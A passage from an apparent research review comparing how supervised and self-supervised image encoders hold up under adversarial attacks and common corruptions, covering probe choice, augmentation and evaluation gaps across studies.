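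They also removed false negatives during adversarial pretraining. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 40.8% to 43.1% for RoCL and from 39.8% to 41.3% for ACL, averaged over five runs. Their RoCL baseline is 12 points above the result that Fan and colleagues reported with a frozen encoder and a clean probe. Their network was larger, and their classifier may also have been different. We don't know which classifier they used, so we cannot compare the two results.

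### Corruption before and after pretraining

Van Assel and colleagues' results are compatible with the favourable corruption results, because their corruptions were already present in pretraining. They applied a fixed corruption to every CIFAR-10 image, trained on the corrupted images, and tested on images with the same type and severity of corruption. For fog and frost, SimCLR's accuracy fell from about 80% to about 40% as severity rose, while supervised accuracy stayed fairly stable. Both kinds of training used the same augmentations and five seeds each, so the difference is not due to augmentation choice or a single lucky run.

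*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* found the same in its comparable test. When the pretraining images were brightened or shuffled, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 16.7% on average for supervised training and by 20.3% to 25.2% for four self-supervised methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 6.65% for supervised training and by 28.0% for MoCo v2.

Van Assel and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for linear encoders. An encoder trained to match two views of an image prefers components that vary between images but stay stable under augmentation. With unlimited data, it ranks each component by

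variance between images / (variance between images + variance added by augmentation).

Suppose a useful component has a variance of 4 and augmentation adds another 4, so the ratio of original to total variance is 0.5. A noise component has a variance of 10 and augmentation adds only 1, so its ratio is 0.91. An encoder with room for one component keeps the noise because its ratio is higher. More images don't help, because the formula doesn't distinguish noise from useful components. With enough labelled images, a supervised model can learn to ignore the noise because it does not predict the label.

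The remedy is to add similar noise during augmentation. If augmentation adds another 10 to the noise component, its ratio falls to 10/21, or 0.48, and the encoder keeps the useful component. In the image experiments, adding fog to the augmentations raised SimCLR's accuracy on foggy images from 49.0% to 67.1% at the second-highest severity. Across 16 corruptions and five severities, adding the matching corruption helped SimCLR in 67.5% of cases. The theory assumes that signal and noise occupy separate components, which is often untrue of real images.

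The shuffling experiments suggest the same cause. Cropping a shuffled image produces a view whose patches no longer match the fixed shuffling pattern. When the 2022 study cropped first and shuffled afterwards, MoCo v2's mean accuracy over four kinds of shuffling rose from 63.7% to 77.6%, compared with 82.55% on clean images. This was a relative drop of 6%, less than the supervised network's 8%. Most of MoCo v2's disadvantage in that test therefore came from the interaction between shuffling and augmentation.

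Self-supervised networks lost less accuracy than supervised ones when the pretraining data was damaged in other ways. When synthetic images replaced CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 lost 0.93% of its accuracy and the supervised network lost 7.71%. With pretraining on an ImageNet subset with very unequal class sizes, MoCo v2 lost 0.71% and the supervised network lost 3.17%, although the supervised network remained almost 13 points more accurate. Ordinary crops of such images still look plausible, which may explain why contrastive training was less affected.

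### Corruption on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Two studies disagree about encoders pretrained on clean images. Gupta and colleagues tested encoders on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, and found that the drop in accuracy was 33% larger for SimCLR and 12% larger for SwAV than for a supervised ResNet-50. BYOL matched the supervised encoder. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* used nearest-neighbour tests and found that all nine self-supervised ResNet-50 checkpoints had smaller relative drops in accuracy than both supervised ones. The drops averaged 32.8% to 36.5% over five datasets for the self-supervised checkpoints, compared with 39.8% and 40.7% for the supervised ones.

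One possible explanation is that ImageNet-C tests the supervised encoder on the classes it learned in pretraining, while the other study used different datasets. The size of the self-supervised advantage fits this explanation. The mean relative drop was 2 percentage points smaller for self-supervised encoders than for supervised ones on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet, and 11 points smaller on Cars. Çağatan and colleagues found a similar pattern for robustness to attacks. The supervised encoder ranked in the middle on ImageNet and last on five of nine other datasets.

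But the kinds of damage also differed. ImageNet-C contains noise, blur and weather effects, whereas the other study changed brightness and shuffled patches. The other study applied each transformation to the whole dataset, so it also seems to have transformed the labelled images that supply the nearest neighbours. If so, the test measures how much class information survives in the features, not whether a fixed classifier's predictions change. Applying ImageNet-C's corruptions to the smaller datasets, with a probe trained on clean images, would separate these explanations.

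Relative drops exaggerate the advantage of self-supervised encoders. On CIFAR-100, SimSiam's mean drop was 40.8% and the supervised encoder's was 45.3%, but both classified about 35.5% of the corrupted images correctly. SimSiam's drop was smaller because its clean accuracy was lower (59.9% against 65.1%). On Cars, BYOL had a much smaller drop than the supervised encoder (42.9% against 51.2%) but was slightly less accurate on corrupted images (12.8% against 13.1%). BYOL did keep an advantage on the other four datasets, where it was also more accurate on corrupted images.

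### Augmentation, training length and clean accuracy

Differences in training recipes can affect robustness as much as the choice between supervised and self-supervised training. The 2022 corruption study tested two supervised transformers, an original ViT and DeiT, which is trained with heavy augmentation. Strong brightening on CIFAR-100 reduced accuracy by 39.0% for ViT and 11.8% for DeiT, compared with 11.0% for MoCoV3 and 9.7% for DINO. The self-supervised models therefore look much more robust than ViT but barely more robust than DeiT. Augmentation is a plausible cause of the gap between the two supervised models, but they also differ in other ways.

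Differences in augmentation and training length cannot explain much of the gap under adversarial attacks on CIFAR, because Gupta and colleagues trained every network for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same augmentations, although the cross-entropy networks used weaker colour changes. The public ImageNet checkpoints are not matched in this way. In the corruption study, two MoCo v2 checkpoints with different training settings had average drops of 32.8% and 35.7%. This 2.9-point difference within one method is not much smaller than the 4-point gap between the second checkpoint and the better supervised encoder.

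Lower clean accuracy, which could also make self-supervised encoders look less robust, does not explain the results for video. Gupta and colleagues tested networks that recognise human actions in UCF101, a collection of short clips. The contrastive method TCLR reached 75.5% clean accuracy, compared with 59.4% for the supervised network. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, TCLR's accuracy fell to 4.0% and the supervised network's fell to 12.6%.

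Some comparisons between self-supervised methods are hard to interpret because the encoders also differ in architecture. Van Assel and colleagues raised the severity of three corruptions on ImageNet photographs from the lowest to the highest level. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. MAE and DINO both used transformers, so comparing them is informative about the training method. BYOL used a ResNet-50, so architecture could also explain why its result differs from the other two.

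### Newer encoders

Parmar's results show that rankings of more recent encoders are just as sensitive to the evaluation protocol. With a linear probe on ImageNet, DINOv2-Giant, the largest DINOv2 model, kept 12.12% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, while MoCoV3 kept 5.98%. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, MoCoV3 ranked higher, with 3.88% accuracy compared with 3.28% for DINOv2-Giant.

Removing a batch-normalisation layer between the encoder and the probe raised MoCoV3's accuracy to 11.32% under PGD and 6.26% under AutoAttack, but lowered its clean accuracy by 1.78 points. The same change slightly lowered DINOv2-Giant's accuracy under AutoAttack, to 3.08%. Parmar links the effect to the layer's average scale, which was above 1 for MoCoV3 and below 1 for DINOv2. Gradient masking alone is unlikely to explain it, because AutoAttack includes a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.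 The layer probably also changed the class boundaries learned in training.

DINOv2-Giant reached 78.73% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.81% for MoCoV3. This gap is weak evidence about the training objectives, because DINOv2-Giant is a much larger network and had far more pretraining images. It does show that resistance to common corruptions is a poor predictor of resistance to attacks.

None of the studies in the table tested DINOv3, and Odonnat and colleagues measured only its clean accuracy.

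### How close the studies come to a complete comparison

To compare training methods, a study needs to specify the classifier trained on the frozen encoders, train several encoders per method, and test each example against its worst attack. No study in the table reports all three. Gupta and colleagues come closest in their CIFAR experiments, with five training runs and AutoAttack's per-example worst case, but they do not identify the classifier or report the spread between runs. With five networks per method, SimCLR's 4.9-point deficit to the cross-entropy network on CIFAR-10 would be significant if the standard deviation between runs were below about 3.4 points. Its 0.7-point lead after the change to the loss would be significant only if the standard deviation were below 0.5 points.

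Van Assel and colleagues used linear probes and five seeds but tested corruptions instead of attacks. Parmar combined linear probes with AutoAttack but had only one checkpoint of each encoder. Gupta and colleagues trained five encoders per method. Adding clean linear probes to those encoders and publishing AutoAttack's result for every image and run would fill the gap for CIFAR without new pretraining.
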